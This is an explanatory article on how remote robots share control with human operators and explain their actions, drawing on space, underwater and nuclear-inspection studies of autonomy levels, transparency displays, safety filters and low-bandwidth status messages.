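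DLR and the European Space Agency (ESA) provided those options in their next series, Surface Avatar. In a two-hour session in 2023, the astronaut Frank Rubio supervised three robots that had to take a seismometer from a lunar lander and place it on the ground. *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team* (2023) reports that he directed them by pointing and clicking and, when needed, took direct control through a device that let him feel the forces on the robot.

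The last session, on 24 July 2025, had four robots and harder jobs. ESA's four-legged robot Spot searched for sample containers by itself. When it failed to grasp one, it detected the mistake and tried again. Meanwhile, the astronaut Jonny Kim used Rollin' Justin to move the containers to a lander. The partners in the experiment describe Justin's level of autonomy differently. According to ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands*, Kim combined direct control with preset commands to move the containers, whereas DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) describes both robots as collecting the samples autonomously.

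Kim then had to explore a cave with Bert, a small four-legged robot. The team on the ground had deliberately jammed one of its legs. Kim rated the different ways of walking that Bert tried until it found one that worked on three legs. He chose to steer Bert through the cave by joystick, looking through its cameras. He finished every task, including the optional ones, within two and a half hours.

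The interface gave him a map for directing the team and a first-person view for steering one robot. This may protect against mode confusion, because the first-person view constantly reminds the operator which robot is under manual control. However, the sessions were demonstrations with one or two astronauts each, and nobody compared them with sessions at a fixed level. They show that a well-supported astronaut can use several levels in one mission, but not how much time the choice of level saved or how often mode confusion occurred.

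The available levels of autonomy also depend on the communication link. Steering with force feedback needs a steady connection with a delay of less than a second, according to Schmaus and colleagues. An astronaut orbiting Mars could have such a connection, at least when the robot was in view, but controllers on Earth could not, so they would be unable to use this lowest level of autonomy.

### When is a switch worth its cost?

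Each switch takes some of the operator's time and attention, so it has to save more than it takes. In the test with the real robot, operator-only switching saved 38 seconds compared with remote control over about nine switches, a net gain of about 4 seconds per switch. Switching was much less useful with mixed initiative, when the operator and the software kept changing the level back and forth. It saved 17 seconds over 15 switches, or about 1 second each, and that saving was not statistically significant.

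These averages include both useful and pointless switches. An operator who takes over for one difficult doorway may save a minute, while one who changes mode every 30 seconds out of habit probably gains nothing. Designers can discourage habitual switching without preventing useful switches, for example by having operators practise recognising where the robot needs help.

The case for letting a robot change its own level of autonomy is strongest when the operator can't change it. If the radio link to a robot in rubble fails, the software can take over without conflicting with the operator's commands, because none are getting through. The operator is more likely to be confused when the link returns. They may have been steering when the picture froze and may expect the joystick to work as before, but the robot has since turned round and started to retrace its route. The robot should keep control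 until the operator has seen this and asked to take over.

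## What must the robot show its operator?

When contact resumes with a robot that has turned around on its own, the operator has to learn what it is doing, why it turned around and what it will do next. Designers determine how much of this the operator sees, and they can easily do so unintentionally when they choose a level of autonomy.

### Authority and silence

On NASA's eight-level scale, the operator is shown less information as the computer takes over more of the work. Proud and colleagues write that at levels 6 to 8 the person has "decreasing access to information" and less power to override. A designer who chooses level 7 for ranking options therefore also chooses a display that leaves out the computer's reasons.

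How much a robot decides for itself and how much it shows its operator are separate design choices. The Perseverance rover picks its own path across Mars, but its planners can see the paths it rejected in a visualisation tool. A robot with little authority can still show almost nothing. For example, an arm might wait for approval but display only a "ready" light, which gives its operator no basis for deciding whether to approve.

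The scale makes more sense for gathering data, because there the computer takes over the job of filtering. The software doesn't help a pilot who still has to look at every sonar echo. But designers can still choose what the screen shows automatically and what the pilot can open on request. For example, the screen might show one line about a possible leak and a button that opens the pictures.

Slow communication links are a more serious objection. They are one of the main reasons for giving a robot authority, and they cannot carry a full explanation of its decisions. A vehicle deep under an ice shelf, for example, needs more authority and can also report less. But the link limits only what arrives during the mission. The vehicle can record its reasons and deliver them when it returns, and at any level of autonomy its designers can choose which few facts to send first.

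### Action, reasons and forecast

Transparency is how far a robot shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed a model of it in 2014, based on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe three layers of information:

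| Layer | What the robot shows | Example from a submersible |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Its state, goal and plan | "Leaving the pipeline, climbing to 20 m" |
| Reasons | Why it chose the plan, and what limited the choice | "Sonar shows an object across the route" |
| Forecast | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Back on the pipeline in 4 minutes, if the object is less than 30 m wide" |

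The layers are independent, so a display can show a forecast without any reasons. This would suit a pilot who has to approve a manoeuvre in seconds, but not one who has to find out why the vehicle keeps leaving the pipeline.

Showing the robot's reasons is most useful when the operator knows something the robot doesn't. Suppose the submersible makes a long detour round a fishing net marked on its map, but the pilot knows that a ship removed the net last week. If the screen shows only the detour, the pilot may assume there is a good reason for it. The pilot can tell the vehicle to ignore the net if the screen also mentions it.

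### Adding one layer at a time

Researchers have tested the model by giving people the same simulated task with different displays. In one experiment, participants watched a virtual street for threats while keeping track of a robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. In another, students chose between plans that a computer suggested for several uncrewed vehicles (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*). Chen and colleagues summarise both experiments and a repeat of the second.

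Two later experiments, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), used a similar task, in which students had to choose the better of two vehicles for each mission. The table shows what happened when researchers added information.

| Task | What they added | Correct use or awareness | Workload | Response time |
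|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply robot | Reasons, then forecast, then uncertainty | Better awareness with the forecast; no further gain from uncertainty | No change | – |
| Vehicle plans, 2016 | Reasons, then forecast with uncertainty | Best with everything | No change | No change |
| Vehicle plans, repeated | Forecast, then uncertainty | Best with everything | No change | Slower |
| Two vehicles, 2024 | Reasons and forecast together | Accepted more good advice, rejected no more bad advice | Lower | Faster |
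| Two vehicles, 2025 | Reasons and forecast together | No change | – | Faster |

More information usually helped and rarely increased workload, even though a fuller screen takes longer to read. The extra information may have saved participants from working things out for themselves. In the supply robot experiment, participants understood the robot's reasons better when the display also showed its forecast, perhaps because seeing the predicted outcome makes a reason easier to follow.

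There are exceptions. Chen and colleagues mention a target-recognition experiment in which information about the sensors' accuracy helped people make better decisions but slowed them down and increased their workload. The 2025 experiment found no gain in accuracy. But when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled its results with their group's earlier work on the same kind of task, more transparency was associated with faster and more accurate decisions, lower workload and more trust.

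Trained people may benefit too. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and running aground, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in this setting but not mental workload.

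One badly chosen detail can cancel the benefit of giving operators a reason for a recommendation. In a simulated convoy, a computer recommended changes of route. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and some saw the reason with the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Participants who saw the reason without the age were less likely to accept bad recommendations uncritically than those who saw no reason. Those who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

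Chen and colleagues suggest that the report's age was ambiguous. A reader might well take "1 hour" to mean that the fog is an hour away. Operators of remote robots often need to know how old a report is, so designers should include its age, but "fog seen at 14:05" would be clearer. In a second version, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons didn't help anyone much and seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

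### Explanations that persuade

In the 2024 experiment, each of the 131 participants completed 200 missions, half of them with a fuller display. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject the computer's advice. The advice was wrong a quarter of the time because the computer had missed or miscalculated something, such as the effect of rain on a vehicle's speed. The fuller display showed which factors the computer had counted, so a careful participant could see when it had left out the rain.

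Participants with the fuller display trusted the computer more and accepted more of the good advice, but they did not reject more of the bad advice. Many probably took a detailed explanation as a sign that somebody had done the work properly, instead of using it to check the advice. For a robot, a fuller display may make routine work smoother without protecting any better against the robot's worst mistakes.

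The researchers also told about half of the participants how confident the computer was. Advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90 per cent of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60 per cent of the time. Overall, the labels made no difference. People relied less on the less confident advice and so caught more of its errors, but they also rejected more of it when it was right.

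Simple arithmetic helps to explain this. The two labels appeared about equally often, so someone who accepted everything would be right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted the "highly confident" advice and rejected the rest would be right

(90% + 40%) / 2 = 65% of the time.

When people choose between two options without checking the advice they are given, a confidence label improves their decision only if "less confident" advice is wrong more often than right. Otherwise, the label helps by showing people which advice to check, and only if they check it. In an earlier experiment on ice forming on aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could benefit from rejecting it without checking.

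Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose whether to see the fuller display, as a way to get them to look at it. Participants chose it on 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate. They did not choose it more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. If mission operators behave similarly, a robot should show its reasons without being asked when the stakes are high.

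### Why is the vehicle spiralling up?

Underwater vehicles often do sensible things that look like faults. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that interrupts its journey to surface for a satellite position fix, which it can't get underwater. An operator who doesn't know why it surfaced may abort the mission unnecessarily.

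*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat system that answers questions about such behaviour. The researchers had an expert watch recorded missions and say aloud why the vehicle was probably acting as it did, then turned these explanations into a decision tree, a branching set of possible reasons. When an operator asks a question, the software compares the tree with the data received so far and rates its confidence in each reason as high (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80) or low (below 40).

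This method suits a low-bandwidth link because the software can generate explanations on the operator's side from whatever data have arrived. It also works with any vehicle, even one controlled by a neural network. But the explanations are based on an expert's view of how the vehicle behaves, not on a record of what its software did. If the vehicle rises for a reason the expert never thought of, the explanation may be plausible but wrong.

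The team tested three styles of explanation on 21 people who worked with software for these vehicles. Each person watched three videos. In one, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. One group saw a detailed answer with two possible reasons: the vehicle might be getting a position fix at the start of a survey to improve the data, or it might be moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. A second group saw a brief answer with the same two reasons, but without the purpose of the fix or the depth. A third group saw only the most likely reason at that moment, in detail.

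Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far the explanations had increased their understanding.

| Style | How the vehicle works | What it was doing | Trust in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 77% |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68% |
| Several reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72% |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons received the highest ratings for understanding. The differences in understanding were statistically significant, but those in trust were not. In another video, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. This seemed to confuse people who had seen only one reason, because the system appeared to contradict its earlier explanation. People who had seen every possible reason had less cause for surprise.

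An earlier study of song recommendations found that full, detailed explanations worked best. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think their own participants already knew the details and found them distracting. A rescue worker who has never used such a vehicle might need the full explanation.

The evidence is thin. People rated their own understanding but weren't tested on it, so a convincing wrong explanation could have scored as well as a correct one. Each group had only seven people, and the researchers appear to have counted each person's answers to the three videos separately, which would make the result look more certain than it is. A later paper on the same system, *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), says more modestly that the system's explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models.

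The group has since studied robots that fail to finish an inspection. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie showed videos of these robots to people recruited online. In some circumstances, an explanation that included the robot's recent history increased people's trust and confidence and helped them keep an accurate picture of the robot. This history should be useful to an operator who has just returned from another task, but greater trust is good only if the robot is reliable.

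### A robot that records its reasons

A robot can give the real reasons for its actions only if it has recorded them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that makes this possible. One part of the software, the "central executive", receives all the robot's information. Other parts may exchange data directly, but they must send the central executive a copy.

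The central executive contains two programs. One makes the main decisions, such as where to go next. It stores conclusions drawn from sensor readings as logical statements and uses them to choose among plans people wrote in advance. The other program, the explainer, records the sensor readings, the logical statements and the plan they triggered. Neural networks may do narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in pictures, but they don't make the main decisions.

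In the example, a wheeled robot patrols a store of low-level nuclear waste, measuring radiation near steel drums. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. When its operator asks why, the explainer builds an answer from the sensor reading, the statement that something is in the way, and the rule against collisions. It could also send a picture of the obstacle.

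The operator needs the picture as well as the record because the record shows only what the software took to be true. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for a drum, its explanation will accurately describe a wrong decision, and the operator can find the error only by looking at the picture.

The explainer can also answer questions about things the robot has not done. A nuclear inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?", knowing that X is too close to a drum. The explainer runs the instruction through the decision program without moving the robot, and reports that the plan would break the distance rule. Inspectors could test many safety rules this way before the robot enters the building. A correct answer shows that the robot applies the rule to its map, but the map could still have the drums in the wrong place.

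Luckcuck and colleagues also want explanations to suit the person and the situation, with shorter answers when time is limited. They had not yet built the system in 2022. A robot whose single neural network turns camera images directly into movements could not use the design without major changes, because it has no separate statements and plans to record.

### When a safety filter steps in

Engineers who do use a neural network to steer can at least explain the limits around it. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe STARS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme on satellites that inspect other satellites. A neural network proposes each movement, and a separate program checks it against safety rules, such as keeping a minimum distance and not pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun. If the movement is safe, the filter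 lets it through. If not, one type of filter replaces it with the safe command that differs least from the proposed one:

choose u to minimise |u − u_proposed|², subject to every safety rule.

For example, if the network proposes approaching at 2 metres a second and the limit at that distance is 1.5, the satellite approaches at 1.5.

The interface lets the operator switch rules on or off, change their limits and rank them by importance. Before a manoeuvre, it shows several courses of action and the satellite's probable path for each. A timeline then shows when the filter intervened and which rule caused it. The designers based this on Chen's model, so that operators could see what the system commanded, why, and what it was likely to do next.

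The timeline can show why the satellite slowed down, but not why the network commanded a higher speed. It may still be a useful warning, because the STARS team found that networks came to depend on the filter during training if nothing penalised them for triggering it. An operator who sees the filter intervene every few minutes should therefore ask whether the network is suitable for the job, even if the satellite has broken no rules.

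Hobbs and colleagues designed the interface with help from Space Force personnel but had not yet tested its effectiveness. They say further research must establish whether it improves awareness or makes trust better calibrated.

### How much must the operator know now?

How much an operator needs to know changes during a mission. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots in jobs such as search and rescue, mine inspection and aircraft manufacturing. All 16 agreed that their need for awareness varied. They needed more in difficult surroundings and when the robot was in danger, and usually less when the robot was performing well.

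The researchers compare the awareness an operator needs at a given moment with what the operator actually has. They describe five kinds of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Excess: the operator follows more than necessary | Watching a capable robot closely and losing sight of the wider mission |
| Incomplete: part of the picture is missing | Being unable to decide what to do when one source of information fails |
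| Inaccurate: the operator believes something false | Thinking that a robot was broken when it was planning, and disrupting its work |
| Late: the operator notices a problem after a delay | Realising too slowly that two robots were trying to pass in a narrow tunnel |
| Lost: the operator never notices | Watching one robot while another drove into a concrete ditch |

More information would help with some of these mismatches and make others worse. The robot in the tunnel needed an alarm. The one that was planning needed a better label than "not moving". The operator who watched too closely might have needed fewer messages.

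Most of the people interviewed were engineers or robotics researchers, and they were describing events from memory. What an operator needs to know is also much easier to identify after a mission than during it. Senaratne and colleagues provide a way to describe the problem, but designers still need a rule for deciding in advance what to show.

One possible rule is to compare how long a fact takes to learn with how long the operator will have before taking over. If a pilot needs 15 seconds to work out where the pipeline is but may get only 10 seconds' warning, the pilot must already know where it is. If the vehicle can hover for 45 minutes, the pilot can find out after the alarm. A safe state such as hovering therefore reduces what an operator has to know beforehand, if the robot sends the right facts when it stops.

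### A message over a very slow link

Suppose the untethered submersible, 6,000 metres down, detects something across its route and stops. Its acoustic link carries 20 bits a second. A coarse picture of 80,000 bits, the size William Verplank assumed, would take 67 minutes to send, but the vehicle can hover for only 45 minutes.

The submersible and the ship can store the same list of numbered phrases, so that the submersible sends numbers and the ship's computer turns them back into words. The figures below are invented, but the message would fit into 120 bits.

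| Part of the message | Value | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Message number | 3 | 3 |
| Time of the stop | 14:32:10 | 17 |
| Position and height | 212 m east and 40 m north of the start; 6 m above the seabed | 36 |
| Current action | Hovering | 4 |
| Most likely reason | Cable across the route, medium confidence | 8 |
| Other possible reason | Shoal of fish, low confidence | 8 |
| Distance and direction of the object | 9 m, straight ahead | 12 |
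| Time it can wait | 45 minutes | 8 |
| What it will do after that | Return along its own track | 4 |
| Orders it can carry out | Wait, climb over, return | 4 |
| Check for transmission errors | – | 16 |

The message takes 6 seconds to send and 4 seconds to travel. The pilot then sees:

> The robot stopped at 14:32:10 and is hovering 6 m above the seabed, 212 m east and 40 m north of its starting point. There is an object 9 m ahead. The robot may have stopped because of a cable across the route (medium confidence) or a shoal of fish (low confidence). It can wait until 15:17, then will return along its own track. The possible orders are to wait, climb over or return.

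Sending the same text letter by letter would take about two minutes. The message covers all three layers of Chen's model and gives two brief reasons instead of one long one. It uses clock times because "45 minutes" would be ambiguous if the message arrived late. The vehicle should repeat the message until the ship confirms receipt. The message number lets the ship recognise a repeat and display it only once.

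The deadline is probably the most important line. Without it, the pilot doesn't know whether to answer at once or finish another job first. It also lets the pilot know that the vehicle will turn back if no order reaches it by 15:17.

The pilot still can't tell a cable from a shoal of fish, and the confidence labels alone don't justify climbing over the object. The pilot could ask for a small picture of just the object. A picture of 64 by 64 points in four shades of grey would need 8,192 bits and take about 7 minutes to send, well within the time available. The vehicle shouldn't send the picture unasked, because doing so would block the link for 7 minutes even if the pilot already knew about the cable.

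A numbered list of reasons for stopping can include only those that somebody foresaw. One number should therefore mean "no known reason", and the vehicle should send it with the readings that made it stop. Otherwise the software has to pick the closest reason on the list, and the pilot will get a clear but misleading message.

Large language models could eventually make the conversation more flexible. Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, combine several of them with a structured store of knowledge about underwater vehicles. In simulation, their system checks whether a vehicle can do a mission, plans it and carries it out, involving the operator in both the planning and the execution. A similar model on the ship could answer the pilot's questions about the 120 bits, but it might also add a reason the vehicle never sent. Fixed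 sentences are still the safer choice for a message about a stopped vehicle. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used them because their military and energy customers preferred wording that did not vary.
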